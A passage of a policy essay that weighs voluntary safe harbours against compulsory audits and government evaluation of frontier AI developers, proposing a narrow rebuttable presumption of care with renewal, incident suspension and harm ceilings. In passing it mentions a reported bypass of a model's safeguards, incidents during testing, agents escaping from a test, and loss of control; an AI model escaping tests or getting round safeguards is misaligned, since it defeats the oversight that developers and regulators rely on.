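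Courts can already give developers some credit for good practice, as the Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case about a tugboat with no working radio. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A developer that went beyond common practice could use the same reasoning in its defence. It would have less certainty than under a safe harbour, but a court could still consider whether its precautions matched the danger.

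Those who favour compulsory assessment see no need to reward developers for cooperating. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, objects that developers can leave a voluntary scheme at any time. In June, OpenAI proposed compulsory outside audits and wrote that liability rules should not provide "blanket safe harbors", even though it might benefit from legal protection. Its blueprint also called for the government to evaluate the most capable models before release.

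Khan doubts this would bind developers as firmly as it sounds. Under the blueprint, the government could recommend changes but not stop a release, and the developer could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. She calls the line on safe harbours "a stance rather than a standard", since it leaves open whether following the rules would be a defence or only evidence of due care. The blueprint rules out blanket protection but could still allow a narrower form.

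Supporters of voluntary protection can reasonably object to compulsory audits because, as Khan herself says, a pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI barely exists. If every developer had to hire an auditor next year, some audits would probably be poor, and even those would give the developer a report to show to a court. A voluntary scheme could start with the developers that are ready and the risks that assessors understand, but it would also let the least prepared developers wait.

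Government evaluation can begin without first building a market of private assessors. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an advocacy group that wants federal AI rules, would have officials examine every large frontier developer from the outset. They would check whether a developer follows its own safety plan and whether the plan is good enough. Private assessors could later help check whether developers follow their plans, but only in areas where the government had certified that enough qualified assessors existed. No examination result from either would give a developer "immunity, safe harbor, or a presumption against liability".

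Sexton worries about relying on the government because agencies can be slow and politicians can interfere. In June 2026 the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. It acted after another company reported a way around the model's safeguards, rather than after a systematic evaluation, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton suggests that private assessors might be quicker and harder for the White House to influence, but that they could become rubber stamps if developers pay them.

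ARI proposes limiting officials' powers by law. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This would restrain politically motivated shutdowns but would not speed up slow evaluations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton wants at least $100 million a year, and Khan warns that even this might not be enough to compete with industry salaries.

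*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, supports laws under which developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It adds that California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

There are so few frontier developers that the case for offering them legal protection in exchange for cooperation looks weak. A tax authority offers safe harbours partly because it can't examine every small business, but a well-funded agency could examine five companies. The best remaining argument for protection is that legislators may refuse to pass a compulsory scheme. In that case, a voluntary one might be better than nothing, provided that a careless developer couldn't use it to escape lawsuits over risks that nobody had properly tested.

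### What a limited presumption would need

A legislature could offer some protection through a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care that covers only the risks an assessor has tested. A developer that passed only a test on cyberattacks could not rely on the presumption in a lawsuit over a biological weapon. The presumption would not cover risks that nobody can yet measure, such as loss of control. ARI would accredit assessors separately for each type of risk, which fits this approach.

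The certificate should also specify the model version and its safeguards, because a developer can make the same model more dangerous by removing a filter or giving it access to more tools. Since the 2026 incidents happened during testing, the certificate would have to cover internal use as well as the public release.

Narrow certificates need frequent renewal, which can drive away careful developers. In the example, if both developers released four versions a year and each version needed the full rigorous test, the careful developer would have to pay 60 a year to avoid part of an expected liability of 40, so it would not seek certification. A shorter test for minor updates could solve this. If the first version cost the careful developer 15 and each of the other three cost 1, it would pay 18 and still gain 2 when certification removed half its liability. Someone other than the developer would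 have to decide which updates were minor. The certificate should also expire after a few months even if the model doesn't change, because people find new ways to misuse existing models.

A serious incident should suspend the presumption for the risk concerned until an assessor has reassessed it. The suspension should run from the date of the incident, not from when the developer discovered it. Otherwise a developer that took three months to notice a break-in would keep three months of protection that a more alert rival would have lost.

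This rule could also discourage developers from looking for incidents. Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records, and a developer that never searched would have kept its certificate. The legislature could shorten the suspension for developers that find and report their own incidents, much as violators gain by confessing in Kaplow and Shavell's model. It could also require every developer, as a condition of certification, to search its records when another certified developer reports a new kind of incident, as Anthropic searched its own after the attack on Hugging Face.

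All this depends on a usable definition of an incident. Khan points out that Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyber incidents and that, four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report. OpenAI's blueprint would cover critical incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out agents that escape from a test.

The Gujarat experiment suggested how to keep assessors honest, but those methods are harder to apply when there are only five developers to assess. ARI would cap the share of an assessor's revenue that comes from any one developer. An assessor that worked equally for all five would still get 20% of its revenue from each, so a cap below 20% would prevent assessors from working only for these developers. Paying assessors through a government-run fund, as ARI also proposes, would probably do more to keep them honest. The assessors'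 own safeguards need checking too, since Virkkunen's list of incidents included some at independent organisations that test models.

Finally, the presumption needs a ceiling on the harm it covers. This differs from the nuclear cap, which limits what a company pays after a large accident. Under a harm ceiling of, say, $500 million, a certified developer would have the presumption if its model caused a hospital $2 million in losses, but a court would judge its conduct without the presumption if the model helped cause a $5 billion blackout. The developer might still be unable to pay for harm that large, so the legislature might also require insurance. As Khan says, liability doesn't undo a catastrophe, which is a reason to let an authority stop a dangerous release even if the developer is certified.

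Each of these limits makes the presumption safer for the public and less attractive to developers. Suppose it covers only the measurable risks, which account for 40% of each developer's expected liability, and halves that part. Taking the rigorous test would save the careful developer 8 but cost it 15, and would save the careless one 20 but cost it 70, so neither would volunteer. A legislature that wanted both developers examined would have to make the test compulsory, and could then offer the presumption as a modest benefit for passing it.
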